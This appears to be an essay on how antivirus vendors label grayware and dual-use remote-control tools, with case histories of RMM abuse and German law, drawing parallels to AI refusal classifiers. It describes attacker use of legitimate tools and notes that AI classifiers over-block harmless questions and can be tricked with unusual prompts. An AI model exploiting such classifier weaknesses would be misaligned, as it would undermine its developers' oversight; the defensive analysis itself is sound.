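# What antivirus vendors learned from classifying grayware, and what it implies for AI refusals

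## Software that works like malware but may be legitimate

Grayware falls between clearly malicious and clearly harmless software. It does some of what malware does, or similarly annoys people and puts them at risk, but lawful companies make it and some people want it. Since the late 1990s, antivirus vendors have had to decide what to call such programs and whether to block them. AI developers now face a similar decision when someone asks a model for help that could serve a defender or an attacker.

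IT providers install remote monitoring and management (RMM) software on company laptops so that a help desk can run commands and fix faults from elsewhere. In July 2026, attackers were also installing one such program, made by MSP360. *Phishing Abuses RMM Tools for Persistent Access* (Raghavan, Kannan and Chakri, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes fraudulent emails that put the program on victims' machines, where the attackers used it to install a second remote-control product, ScreenConnect. The emails promised a Zoom installer, a PDF reader update or an e-card. *Phishing lures install two IT admin tools for backup access* (IntelFusions, 2026) reports that victims received a genuine, digitally signed copy of MSP360's program, and that many of the differently named files were the same package. Windows asked each victim to approve the installation, as it would ask an employee whose help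 desk had sent the file, and the attack went ahead if the victim agreed.

Thieves can make money from this access without writing any malware. In *Protecting Against Malicious Use of Remote Monitoring and Management Software*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a campaign it identified in October 2022, whose targets included federal employees. Criminals posing as a help desk got people to download ScreenConnect or AnyDesk, connected to their computers and persuaded them to log in to their bank accounts. They then altered the account summary to show a refund that was too large, and asked the victim to pay back the difference. The agency warned that RMM software "generally does not trigger antivirus or antimalware defenses". Markovic (2026) reported in *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in that looks like business* that attackers used legitimate RMM software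 in 45% of the endpoint incidents (roughly, those on computers and not in online accounts) that the security company Huntress recorded in the first quarter of 2026. Markovic noted that the malicious copy can behave the same way as the approved one.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

Most antivirus products combine several detection methods. The oldest is the signature, a sequence of bytes that seems unique to a particular piece of malware. Analysts run new malware on an isolated test machine, watch what it does and pick out such a sequence, and every customer's scanner then searches files for it. According to Rutgers University's course notes *Defenses Against Malware*, signatures are reliable and rarely match an innocent file. But they catch only malware that somebody has already found, and attackers encrypt or compress their code differently for each victim so that the bytes no longer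 match.

Heuristics, or rules of thumb, fill part of that gap. The scanner gives a file points for each suspicious trait, such as code that records keystrokes or hides windows, and flags the file once the total passes a threshold. According to Zeltser's *How antivirus software works*, the biggest drawback of this method is that it can accidentally flag legitimate files. Compressed code is a typical cause of these mistakes, because honest developers compress programs to make them smaller or harder to copy, while malware authors do it to hide their code.

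Behavioural detection looks at what a program does once it runs. Disguising the code helps an attacker less here, because a program that steals keystrokes still has to read the keyboard. Reputation is based mostly on information from outside the file, including who signed the program, where it came from and what other computers have reported about it. Microsoft lists these methods among the engines in its scanner, Defender. Defender also sends unfamiliar files, or descriptions of them, to Microsoft's servers, where machine-learning models assess them.

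The MSP360 program would pass most of these checks. A detection signature that matched the thief's copy would also match every legitimate copy. The program accepts remote commands, which is suspicious, but that is its purpose. Its digital signature is genuine, and scanners commonly let files from trusted publishers through. The thief's copy differs in who sent it and whether the machine's owner understood what it was for, and the file contains very little of that information.

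A scanner makes a false positive, or false alarm, when it treats a harmless file as harmful, and a false negative, or miss, when it lets a harmful file through. Lowering the threshold for flagging a file produces more false alarms, and raising it produces more misses. A better detection method can reduce both errors for ordinary malware, but not for dual-use software, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends without any change. Suppose 1,000 computers hold identical copies of a remote-control program, and thieves installed 50 of the copies. A scanner that judges the file alone must treat every copy the same way, whatever its threshold, so it either blocks them all and raises 950 false alarms or allows them all and makes 50 misses.

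### Two families and many names

The usual definition of malware excludes programs that work like malware but may be legitimate. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, defines malware as a program that someone covertly inserts into another program with the intent to destroy data, intrude or otherwise compromise the victim's system. Secrecy and intent are facts about people, so a scanner has to infer them. The handbook also notes that keystroke loggers and remote administration tools are, strictly speaking, outside the definition because they cannot infect a machine on their own, but that antivirus software detects them anyway.

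Some grayware consists of consumer programs that irritate or expose their users, such as adware, which displays advertising and often gathers browsing data, and toolbars bundled with other programs. Vendors call these potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) or potentially unwanted applications (PUAs), and they mean "potentially" literally. Trend Micro's *Potentially Unwanted Application* notes that people may not want a program even though they agreed to install it, while others find the same program useful enough to tolerate its effects. F-Secure's *Classifying Potentially Unwanted Applications (PUAs) and Unwanted Applications (UAs)* ties the label to the user's context. A network monitor is useful to the administrator who runs it but may be unwelcome to the employee whose workstation it monitors.

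The other family consists of dual-use tools. Kaspersky, another antivirus company, calls them riskware, meaning legitimate programs that can cause damage in the hands of malicious users. The company describes the remote-control program WinVNC as a necessity for system administrators, but its analysts have also recorded cases in which someone secretly installed it to take over another person's computer. Password recovery tools reveal passwords to intruders as readily as to owners who have forgotten them. The circumstances sometimes indicate misuse. For example, malicious programs often install mIRC, an ordinary chat client, for their own use and usually save it in the Windows folder, so a copy there almost always means an infection.

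Vendors do not agree on where to draw the line between the two families. Kaspersky's *Other companies terms* maps the competitors' terms "grayware", "PUP", "PUA" and "potentially unwanted technologies" to the same three Kaspersky classes: Adware, Riskware and Pornware. One company's term can therefore cover both an advertising toolbar and an administrator's remote-control program, which Kaspersky classifies separately. Trend Micro's *About Spyware/Grayware*, for example, lists adware, joke programs and hacking tools (software for testing or breaking security) under one heading. Vendors also describe the software differently. Kaspersky's *About computer protection against certain legitimate applications* begins with the lawful user, while Trend Micro's list mentions only hackers.

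| Source | Heading | Remote-control program | Password tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | Legitimate applications (riskware) | System administrators use it widely; hackers plant it secretly | Recovers forgotten passwords; hackers plant it secretly |
| Trend Micro | Spyware/grayware | Helps hackers access and control computers | Helps hackers decipher user names and passwords |
| Souppaya and Scarfone | Attacker tools | A type of backdoor | A component of attackers' toolkits |

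Labels could also change between editions of a product. In *Norton AntiVirus 2005 treats Radmin as a Virus*, a post to a security mailing list, Sowhat (2004) recalled that Norton's 2004 edition had marked the remote-control program Radmin as potential malware, while the 2005 edition labeled it a hacking tool. Sowhat also quoted Trend Micro's entry for Radmin, which began, "This hacking tool is actually a commercial software used for network administration."

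### From remote control to advertising

The arguments over remote control go back to 1998. A Swedish programmer, Carl-Fredrik Neikter, wrote NetBus early that year, and Back Orifice came out in August, according to Indiana University's *What is Back Orifice?*. Either program gave its operator control of someone else's Windows computer. In *Back Orifice*, the antivirus company Sophos conceded that many commercial products offered the same sort of control, but it objected to how Back Orifice was installed. The program installed itself under a file name that was a blank space, deleted the original installer and, by its makers' account, could attach itself to another program and install silently when that program ran. Sophos called it an "undesirable application". Later academic work used much the same criteria. *Growth And Commoditization of Remote Access Trojans* distinguishes a Trojan (a malicious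 program in disguise) by its installation without consent, secret control and concealment on the machine.

The hacker group Cult of the Dead Cow, which made Back Orifice, presented its 1999 sequel as a remote administration tool. In ITPro Today's *Back Orifice 2000*, a columnist answered that it became a Trojan "the instant somebody uses the tool for ill-intent", but no scanner could apply that test to a file before anyone used it.

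NetBus, meanwhile, gained acceptance, although the main change was in how its maker presented it. Antivirus products detected versions 1.2 to 1.7 as Trojans. Neikter then announced that he no longer wanted people to use it for attacks, and offered version 2 as administration software. The Register reported in *McAfee anti-virus enables employee monitoring* (2000) that by May 2000 McAfee had decided to stop scanning for the commercial edition, NetBus Pro, even though it could still log keystrokes and retrieve stored passwords. Kulakow (2001), in *NetBus 2.1, is it still a Trojan horse*, observed that vendors now considered the program legitimate although it still had the old Trojan's features.

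In the early 2000s, adware raised the same difficulty on home computers. Claria distributed GAIN, which chose banner ads based on a user's browsing and usually came bundled with free software such as the file-sharing program Kazaa. In 2005 the anti-spyware product PestPatrol stopped detecting eight Claria programs, then promised within a week to restore detection. The trade paper eWeek found that vendors had no common definition. PestPatrol scored programs against a public list of 21 points. Microsoft avoided strict public definitions and considered deception and how much control the user had. A Webroot vice president said that software that displays ads is adware, but agreed that there were gray areas, such as the free version of the Opera browser. COAST, a coalition meant to bring the vendors together, had collapsed earlier in 2005 after it admitted a company that distributed ad-serving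 software.

### How an AI system refuses

An AI system receives requests rather than the files a scanner receives, and developers make it refuse requests in two main ways. They can train the model itself to decline, or they can surround it with safety classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as "smaller automated AI systems". These classifiers check both what a user asks and what the model produces, and they stop the model from responding when they detect something potentially harmful. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its biology classifier written rules on what to allow and what to block.

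A system with a fallback sends a blocked request to a less capable model, on the reasoning that a weaker model's answer can do less damage. Anthropic's Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with this arrangement for certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Claude apps notify the user of the switch and label which model answered. Some blocks, such as those on attempts to extract the model's reasoning, have no fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The same page explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so words the user never typed can trigger a block.

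Like antivirus scanners, classifiers produce both misses and false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them with unusual prompts. To reduce misses, the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. According to *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026 and triggered a switch to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal response.

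A request to find the security flaws in a piece of code is hard to judge. The person asking may own the code and want to repair it, or may be planning a break-in, and a good answer to either would list the same flaws. Antivirus vendors face the same problem with a signed file that both help desks and thieves install. It is usually easiest to inspect what a program or an answer makes possible, but that alone does not show whether the use is harmful. That depends on who is using it, for what purpose and with whose consent, and the file or request may not include this information.

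## Judging by capability: hacking tools and remote administration software

Capability-based judgement means classifying a program by what it makes possible, whoever uses it. The argument for this approach has three premises. First, analysts can observe a program's capability by running it on a test machine or taking its code apart. Second, they cannot observe its purpose, since anyone who obtains the file can use it. Third, attackers often use commercial tools instead of writing malware, so a reputable maker is weak evidence that a particular copy is harmless. If these premises are true, capability is the only kind of evidence a vendor always has, and a vendor that ignores it will miss a good deal of crime.

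### What puts a program in the riskware class

With its riskware class, Kaspersky tries to sort legitimate software largely by capability. A program qualifies if a malicious user could make it delete, block, modify or copy data, or disrupt computers or networks. Read literally, that covers most software, since any file manager can delete and copy data. In practice, the company works from a list of program types. These are the main ones in the version it published in December 2024.

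| Type | What the program does | Criminal use that Kaspersky names |
|---|---|---|
| RemoteAdmin | Shows and manages a computer's screen from elsewhere | Secret monitoring and control |
| PSWTool | Displays and recovers forgotten passwords | Secret recovery of other people's passwords |
| NetTool | Finds open ports, restarts other computers, runs programs on them | None |
| Monitor | Shows which applications are active and what they exchange with other computers | None |
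| RiskTool | Hides files and windows, ends running processes | None |
| Client-IRC | Connects to chat networks | Spreading malware |
| Server-Proxy | Relays network traffic | Sending spam from the victim's computer |
| FraudTool | Passes itself off as another program | The deception itself |

Kaspersky names no criminal use for network tools, monitors and process managers, so their function alone is enough to put them on the list. Although the class is built around capability, it also includes FraudTool programs. These are typically fake antivirus programs that report infections but neither find nor remove any. They can do very little, and the objection is that they deceive users.

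Capability is therefore observable, but somebody still has to decide which capabilities matter, and a strict rule quickly covers software that nobody wants to ban, such as Remote Desktop, the remote-control feature built into Windows. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reviewed 661 incidents that the company's response teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025, and found that attackers had used Remote Desktop inside the victim's network in 66% of them. Its capabilities and its use in attacks would put it on any list of dangerous tools, but a great many administrators also use it to do their jobs.

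Backdoor Trojans and remote administration programs both let someone control a computer from elsewhere. According to Kaspersky, the difference is that a Trojan can get into a system and install itself, while a legitimate program cannot. An analyst can test for that without knowing anything about the user. But the test is better for classifying programs than incidents. The genuine MSP360 program still counts as legitimate when a thief uses it, because the victim clicks the link and approves the installation. Many Trojans also need somebody to open them. Back Orifice did, and it differed from legitimate programs in how quietly it installed itself afterwards.

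Kaspersky's description of its RemoteAdmin class, updated in March 2025, contains a second test, under which a remote administration program poses no threat if the user or a system administrator installed it. The test does not depend on capability. It is too generous as written, because the people who fell for the fake Zoom installer installed the program without knowing what it was.

Kaspersky's rule about the mIRC chat client better shows how context can change a verdict. A copy in the Windows folder almost certainly means an infection, while one in its usual folder is classed as riskware. The rule makes sense because a person who wants to chat has little reason to install the client among the operating system's files.

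A scanner already has the file's location, so checking it takes little extra work, and a rule like this one should raise few false alarms. But the rule depends on a habit that attackers could easily drop, and it misses a copy that malware has hijacked in its proper folder. A malicious program can write its own scripts into mIRC's configuration file, and the client then carries out an attacker's orders without its owner suspecting anything. To catch that, a scanner has to examine the script rather than the program.

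### One tool, several verdicts

Norton and Trend Micro both labeled the remote-control program Radmin a hacking tool. F-Secure calls it a legitimate administration tool that somebody could convert into a hacker tool by compressing the program file with a packer ("repacking"), bundling it with other programs that install it silently ("repackaging"), or installing it without the user's knowledge or authorization ("trojanizing").

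Only repacking changes the program file, and honest developers compress their programs too. The other two concern delivery. A scanner that checks the installer as it runs can detect that it hides its windows or carries an unrelated game, but one that first checks the machine a week later finds an ordinary copy of Radmin. F-Secure also warns that someone could change the program's settings to make it listen on a different port (a numbered channel for network connections). The company leaves the decision to the machine's owner, who should remove the tool if its presence is "unnecessary or unexpected".

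Vendors disagreed more about Remote Utilities, a remote-control product from a small company. In April 2017 a customer posted a log to the maker's support forum, in the thread *Kaspersky Detection* (Cearlock, 2017), showing that Kaspersky's scanner had deleted the product's server component, which runs on the controlled computer, as a backdoor. Another customer in the thread found that Microsoft Defender had quarantined the viewer, which runs on the administrator's computer. The maker's staff called the Kaspersky detection a false positive and contacted Microsoft, but a third customer reported the Defender problem again in September 2018. Trend Micro also has an entry for the product, which lists the name that a fourth company, Sunbelt, gave the same sample.

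| Company | What it examined | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | A self-extracting package | Hacking tool, not destructive |
| Sunbelt | The same package | Generic Trojan |
| Kaspersky | The server component, inside an installer | Backdoor, deleted |
| Microsoft | The viewer | Quarantined |
| The maker | The Kaspersky detection | False positive |

These companies disagree partly because they did not all examine the same file. Trend Micro's automated analysis describes a package that arrives through other malware or an unwitting download and contacts a possibly malicious address. That sounds like a criminal's copy, but the package also contained a license agreement and 19 language files, which are ordinary parts of a commercial product. "Hacking tool" may be a fair name for how somebody used that package but not for the product inside it. Kaspersky's verdict is harder to explain, because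 its own scheme has a class for legitimate remote administration programs. The installer's file name ended in "mod", so the customer may have used a customized version, and one set up to install quietly would look more like a Trojan.

The server component is dangerous to the person whose computer it runs on, because it lets someone else in. The viewer that Defender quarantined gives nobody access to the machine it runs on. Any danger it poses is to other people, but the customer who lost it was the administrator. Network scanners and many hacking tools also pose a risk to people other than their user. A judgement based on capability has to specify who might be harmed, and antivirus vendors usually have a contract with only one of the parties.

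### The same client under someone else's control

ConnectWise's ScreenConnect has a client that runs on the managed computer and a server through which a technician sends it commands. A genuine client accepts commands from whichever server is named in its settings. *Twelve Minutes in ScreenConnect's Backstage* (Johnson, 2026) describes a user who clicked a fake PDF link, installed a client that connected to an attacker's server, and shut the laptop for the night. Twelve hours later, someone connected in Backstage, a hidden mode, and spent twelve minutes on the machine with SYSTEM privileges, which allow almost anything on a Windows computer.

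A company that runs its own ScreenConnect server knows the server's address and can treat any client that contacts a different server as an intrusion. Huntress' *RMM Abuse* recommends keeping a record of approved tools, with the hash of each program file (a short code computed from its contents) and the addresses each tool should contact, and investigating anything that does not match. An antivirus vendor with customers in thousands of companies has no such record unless each customer supplies one, because the trusted servers differ from one customer to the next.

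Without the list, the other signs are weak. Huntress' *RMM Abuse Is Up 277%* explains that approved and criminal installations run the same installer, end up in the same place on the disk and often contact the same vendor's infrastructure. A remote-control program that starts from an email may be legitimate, because help desks email such links all day. Behavioral detection doesn't help much either while the attacker does nothing. In one case, a user clicked a ScreenConnect lure in February, and the attacker first signed in that July. The alert came only when the attacker started sending spam from the victim's email account.

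A list of approved tools can miss an attacker who uses one of them. In another incident that Huntress handled, an attacker used a support technician's stolen password to log in to an IT provider's remote-management software. The provider had chosen, installed and approved the program, and the server was the right one, but the person giving the commands was not authorized. The attacker's use of the tool revealed the intrusion, which included attempts to map the network and remove Huntress's own software. Huntress contained it about 12 minutes after the first command.

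Secret access can also serve a good purpose. Matt Caldwell, who directs fraud prevention at the remote-control company AnyDesk, has described how his team used ScreenConnect to get into the systems of a scam call center in India. The team watched a 90-minute call with a victim, shut down the scammers' dialing software before any money moved and phoned the victim. ScreenConnect functioned as a backdoor here, and the machines' owners had not agreed to it, but most people would want the operation to succeed. A scanner on the call center's computers would still have been right to raise an alarm, given the evidence available to it.

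In some attacks the surrounding files do reveal the criminal. On November 11, 2026, an intruder used several ScreenConnect control panels to install attacker-controlled copies of the client on at least 288 computers in 48 organizations, reaching about a third of them in the first ten minutes (Otto, 2026, *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*). The attack toolkit stopped the legitimate client, replaced it with the attacker's copy and reused the real client's code libraries, so the machine still looked normal. Huntress traced the intrusion to an add-on that bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and instead accepted a shared key, which was blank by default in two versions of the add-on.

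A help desk has no obvious use for a toolkit that stops one remote-control client and substitutes another. Vendors can therefore call the toolkit malware and write a signature for it without classifying ScreenConnect itself. F-Secure applies the same reasoning to repackaged copies of Radmin. The approach works as long as the scanner can examine the package. Once the toolkit has run and been removed, the scanner can examine only a remote-control client configured to use the wrong server.

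### How much crime uses commercial tools

The premise that attackers use off-the-shelf tools has the most evidence. According to CISA (2023), remote access software appeals to attackers because it takes little development work, can get around firewall rules and controls on what staff may install, and can be reused across intrusions. A criminal who rents or steals it gets a working tool that somebody else maintains.

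Using data from more than 230,000 customer organizations, Huntress (2026) reported that abuse of remote-management tools rose 277% in 2025 and appeared in 24% of the incidents it observed. The share had been 7% in 2024, according to Channel Dive. Huntress also reported that the use of traditional hacking tools fell 53% in 2025 and that remote access Trojans fell 20%. Microsoft's *The state of cyber defense* reports that 79% of the ransomware cases the company's incident response team observed in 2025 involved at least one remote-management tool.

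These percentages are not comparable. Huntress's 24% is a share of everything it saw in 2025, while the 45% that Markovic reported covers only endpoint incidents in the first quarter of 2026. Huntress also reported nearly 40% for cases that reach its Tactical Response team, which presumably gets the more serious ones. Microsoft's 79% covers only ransomware. The higher numbers come from narrower or more severe sets of cases, so the four figures are not evidence of a trend.

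The size of the increase also calls for some caution. Huntress sells a product that controls remote-management tools, and many of its customers are IT providers or depend on them, the businesses where such tools are most common. Sophos, which had a smaller set of cases, saw much less change. AnyDesk was still the remote-access tool that attackers abused most, and only five of the 30 most common attack tools differed from the year before. Sophos also found no general decline in hacking tools. Use of Impacket, a free toolkit for attacking and testing Windows networks, rose 83%, though the commercial testing tool Cobalt Strike barely made the top 35. Huntress was counting incidents and Sophos was mostly ranking tools, so both could be right. It is safe to conclude that attackers now routinely use commercial remote-control tools in serious intrusions, more alongside the older tools than in place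 of them.

Some of the official cases involve programming errors instead of misused features. CISA (2025) warned that ransomware groups had been breaking in through unpatched copies of SimpleHelp, another remote-management product, since January 2025. One group used it to reach the customers of a company that supplies billing software to utilities. The attackers exploited errors in versions 5.5.7 and earlier. A software update fixes those errors, but it can't fix the ScreenConnect cases in which the client did exactly what ConnectWise designed it to do.

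For a vendor choosing a verdict, the main weakness of all these figures is that they are shares of incidents rather than installations. Even if thieves used remote-management software in every recorded attack, the great majority of installed copies could still belong to help desks. Channel Dive reported that more than half of the suspicious Atera installations in Huntress's data involved ransomware, which is a good reason to investigate a suspicious copy within the hour. But a scanner would need to know how dangerous an Atera installation is before anyone has noticed anything odd about it, and this figure covers only copies that somebody had already judged suspicious.

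Huntress has described the evidence in two ways, and the later description fits the cases better. In its annual report, it advised companies to treat data about remote-management tools as a "high-confidence signal" of a possible break-in, especially alongside other suspicious activity. In a later article, it called the individual signs "low-fidelity" and conceded that combining them still doesn't give an answer.

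Network scanners present a milder form of the same difficulty. They list the computers on a network and the services those computers offer. Administrators use them to find lost printers or unpatched servers, and intruders use them to decide where to go next. In the Sophos cases, the scanner that attackers abused most was SoftPerfect's Network Scanner, which Kaspersky's scheme would class as a NetTool. The program does no damage by itself, and an intruder can run it only after getting in some other way, so deleting it does not undo the break-in. An unexpected copy is more useful as a clue. If one appears on a receptionist's computer at three in the morning, someone has probably already broken in, though a copy on the network team's laptops would be normal.

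That is why much of the response to this abuse has come from toolmakers and from organizations that know what belongs on their machines, and less from changed antivirus verdicts. Huntress's RMM Guard inventories the remote-management tools on a customer's computers and blocks any that the customer has not authorized, including an attacker's own installation of an approved product. Sophos complains that companies still fail to block whole categories of tools that criminals routinely abuse. It recommends blocking the programming language Python on workstations that don't need it, because Impacket cannot run without it. Python itself is harmless, so the recommendation is reasonable only because it is limited to computers where nobody writes programs. It would be absurd for an antivirus scanner to flag Python everywhere, since developers use the scanner too.

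Makers can act against a criminal's account or server without affecting anyone else's copy. After the November 2026 attacks, ConnectWise disabled five third-party extensions in about 400 customers' systems, but said it had found no flaw in ScreenConnect itself. Caldwell's team traced several call centers in Kolkata to pirated ScreenConnect servers that somebody was renting out, and worked with the security company Netcraft to take down the servers' web domains. Every call center that relied on those servers lost service for days. Other makers have drawn criticism for doing too little at the point of sale. IT providers complain that Atera requires only an email address to start a free trial.

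### The driver that fan-control programs used

The WinRing0 case comes closest to justifying judgement by capability. WinRing0 is a driver that runs with the deepest level of access in Windows so that ordinary programs can communicate with hardware. Programs such as Fan Control, OpenRGB and Libre Hardware Monitor relied on it to read temperatures, set fan speeds and change the color of lights. According to Slashdot's *Windows Defender Now Flags WinRing0 Driver as Security Threat*, it was one of only two free Windows drivers that could reach some of the hardware registers these programs needed.

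In March 2025 Defender began to quarantine the WinRing0 driver. Some monitoring programs stopped working properly, and some users' fans ran at high speed because their control software had lost its driver. TechSpot called the episode a false alarm, but Microsoft said "This detection is valid" and pointed to CVE-2020-14979, the driver's entry in the public catalog of security flaws. According to that entry, quoted in the Norton user forum post *Windows 11/10 is flagging "Winring0" on your PC monitoring, fan control apps*, the driver let any user of the computer, and even programs that Windows trusts very little, read and write any part of memory, and so take full control of the system.

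TechSpot was right that nobody was attacking these users and that Fan Control is not malware, but Microsoft was also right that the driver was vulnerable. A ScreenConnect client accepts commands from one server, so it matters a great deal who controls that server. WinRing0 would accept commands from any program on the machine. The risk therefore depends very little on anyone's purpose, because even if the owner and the fan software's developer were both honest, malware that arrived later could still use the driver to take over. Microsoft's name for the alert, VulnerableDriver, describes a defect and doesn't suggest that anyone meant harm.

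Criminals do exploit drivers in this way. Fox News' *Hackers found a way to turn off Windows Defender remotely* (2025) reported that, since mid-July 2025, a ransomware group had been disabling Defender with a legitimate Intel driver for tuning processors. The report is evidence that this type of risk is real, but not that anyone had attacked Fan Control's users, because Fan Control used a different driver.

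The timing is harder to defend. The flaw had been public for almost five years when the alerts began, and the driver was no more dangerous in March 2025 than it had been a year earlier. Analysts can observe a capability long before a vendor decides to act on it. Microsoft also explains on its support page how to exempt the driver from scanning, though it warns that it does not recommend doing so.

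Developers then replaced the driver. According to Neowin's *Fan Control V240*, version 240 of Fan Control switched from WinRing0 to a newer driver called PawnIO. Anyone who declined to install PawnIO would lose access to the motherboard's sensors, and the developer warned of bugs and advised satisfied users not to update yet. OhmGraphite, another monitoring program, made the same change in September 2025, and its release notes, *nickbabcock/OhmGraphite v0.36.0* (2025), gave the antivirus alerts as the reason. OpenRGB's *Switch from WinRing0 to PawnIO for low level IO* explains that PawnIO uses a separate signed module for each type of hardware controller, and that OpenRGB needs administrator rights to use it. Fan Control can still control fans and OpenRGB can still control lights, but other programs can no longer use the driver to get unrestricted access to memory.

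Fan control never needed that much access, so classifying software by capability alone could remove the danger and, after some months of work by volunteers, preserve the useful function. Remote control has no equivalent fix. Thieves and help desks both need to run commands on a distant computer, and a tool that couldn't do this would be useless to both. A vendor can use capability to judge how much harm a remote control tool could do if misused, and therefore which programs to examine more closely. But whether a given copy is being misused depends on who installed it, who runs the server that controls it, and whether the machine's owner expected to find it there.

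## Judging by intent and consent

Intent-based judgement classifies a program by the purpose of its maker or user, as far as the evidence shows it. For example, it tries to distinguish a thief who installs a remote-control program from a help desk that installs the same one.

"Intent" can mean three things here. The maker's purpose is what the developer wanted people to do with the program. The installer's purpose is what someone wanted when they installed a particular copy. An analyst may also be able to infer a purpose from the design, when a feature is useful for one thing and very little else. These purposes often differ. Neikter gave NetBus a new official purpose but kept its old features, and thieves installed MSP360's program for their own purposes. The design of the toolkit that swapped ScreenConnect clients pointed to a criminal purpose, regardless of who wrote it.

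Vendors can also learn something about the maker from its website, advertising and past conduct, and about the design from the program file, but a scanner usually has almost no evidence about the person who installed the program. Judging by intent therefore suits potentially unwanted programs better than riskware. The maker of an advertising toolbar earns money from every copy, so the maker's purpose matters to everyone who has one. With a remote-control program, the maker may be blameless while the person who installed a given copy is a criminal.

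### G DATA's argument from cost

The German antivirus company G DATA publishes the rules by which it labels programs as potentially unwanted, and it begins them with an argument for inferring the maker's purpose from what the program does. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every function in a program costs time and money to develop, test and maintain.
2. Commercial software is therefore very unlikely to contain functions that its maker does not need.
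3. So an analyst should assume that the maker added each function for a specific purpose.
4. Mistakes happen, but makers can be expected to fix them, especially when they hurt users. Repeated mistakes at the users' expense are not believable.

It follows that a harmful function that stays in the program is deliberate.

The first premise is true of code that a company writes itself, but most programs also include components written by others, and a function in one of those may cost the company nothing. The developers who used the WinRing0 driver wanted to read temperatures and fan speeds, but the driver also provided unrestricted access to memory. The second premise also has exceptions, because old features often remain when removing them would cost more than keeping them.

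Even if the third premise is true, it shows only that a function has a purpose, and that purpose may be harmless. A developer may deliberately make a program start with Windows so that it can check for updates, with slower startup as a side effect. G DATA therefore considers who benefits. Its rules allow a startup entry for update checks but not one that scans for new drivers every time the computer starts, and they require a written justification for any function that does not directly benefit the user.

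The inference depends mostly on the fourth premise, which requires the maker to know about the fault. A small developer who has never received a complaint has not ignored one. The inference is much stronger once somebody has reported the problem and the maker has had time to fix it, or has fixed it and then brought it back under another name.

The argument is strongest for software that behaves differently when it detects a test environment. Analysts usually examine programs on virtual machines (simulated computers). G DATA describes programs that show advertising only on real hardware, or that install the full version on a virtual machine but only a trial version on a customer's computer. It compares this to Volkswagen's "defeat device", which recognized an emissions test and changed how the engine ran. It is hard to see how a check for a test environment could get into a program by accident,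 or what it does for the user.

A check for virtual machines can still have an innocent explanation. In *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues found installers that made this check, and considered whether advertisers who paid per installation wanted to avoid paying for fake ones. They thought it more likely that the advertisers were avoiding security tests, because the virtual machine checks appeared together with checks for antivirus products. This seems right, but the conclusion depended on the antivirus checks as well.

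Besides the cost argument, G DATA considers intent. It accepts that misleading text may come from a bad translation, so it looks at the seller's other products, its history and whether its campaigns run only in certain regions or at certain times. A seller loses credibility by repeatedly breaking the rules, pretending not to know them or "testing" new violations. This is sensible evidence about a company, but it means two programs that do the same thing can receive different verdicts because of who sells them.

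### A criminal law about purpose

German courts have considered a similar question with more at stake. Section 202c of the criminal code, which came into force in August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. The maximum sentence was one year in prison. The government had alarmed people in the security business by stating in its explanation of the bill that a program would qualify even if crime was only one of its objective purposes.

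Three people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a penetration testing company, which simulated break-ins on its clients' networks to find weaknesses. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave students security tools and had heard that a few misused them. The third used Linux and feared that merely installing the network scanner nmap made him a criminal.

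In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to take up the complaints because, as it read the law, none of the three complainants was at risk. It reasoned that a purpose is something a person tries to achieve, so it is not enough for a program to be suitable, or even especially suitable, for crime. Other parts of the criminal code do refer to suitability, such as a provision on counterfeiting equipment, so the legislature presumably meant something narrower by "purpose". The court also pointed to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which the German law implemented and which covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such offences.

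The decision sets one test for the program and one for the accused. The program's developer must have written or modified it intending to use it for these crimes, and that intention must be visible from outside, either in the program itself or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. The accused must be preparing an offence. According to most legal commentators, the accused meets this test by expecting that somebody will use the program for crime and accepting that outcome.

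| Complainant | The program | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Professor | Only suitable for crime, so outside the law | The court did not need to decide |
| Linux user | Only suitable for crime, so outside the law | The court did not need to decide |
| Penetration tester | Some came from anonymous hacker forums and was probably written for crime | Used it with the consent of the systems' owners, so prepared no offence |

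In the tester's case, the court accepted that a defender may need real malware. He could obtain it and share it within his company, even though other visitors to the same forums probably intended to misuse it. The court suggested that he reduce any remaining risk by documenting his procedures and his clients' permission. But someone who posts such a program online for anyone to download may be liable, even if they have a lawful use for it.

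The Chaos Computer Club, a hacker association, had objected to the whole approach. In its submission to the court, *Stellungnahme anläßlich der Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen den § 202c StGB*, Kurz, Lindner and colleagues (2008) argued that a program's purpose comes from the situation in which somebody uses it. Germany's association of computer scientists added that a developer's good intentions never rule out misuse, and that attack programs are indispensable for testing. The court's second test answers much of this objection because it treats the user separately. The first test is still hard to apply to a program that its developer published without explanation, and the court left such details to the lower courts.

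A vendor could use the first test, which some of G DATA's rules resemble, but it would clear nearly all riskware, including the thieves' copies of MSP360. The second test would catch the thieves, but only because a court can question witnesses and read contracts months after the event. A scanner has to decide within seconds, without access to the client's letter of permission. An AI model may similarly have only a user's claim to have such a letter.

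### Consent and control in place of motive

By 2005, anti-spyware vendors could largely avoid judging a software maker's motives by asking what the user had agreed to and could still change. The Center for Democracy and Technology in Washington led the Anti-Spyware Coalition, whose members included Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL and McAfee. The coalition based a common definition on these questions, publishing a draft in July 2005 and the final version that October.

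According to The Register, a program counted as spyware, or as otherwise potentially unwanted, if it arrived "without appropriate user consent and/or" worked in a way that reduced the user's control over any of these:

- material changes that affect the user's experience, privacy or system security
- the use of the computer's resources, including which programs are installed on it
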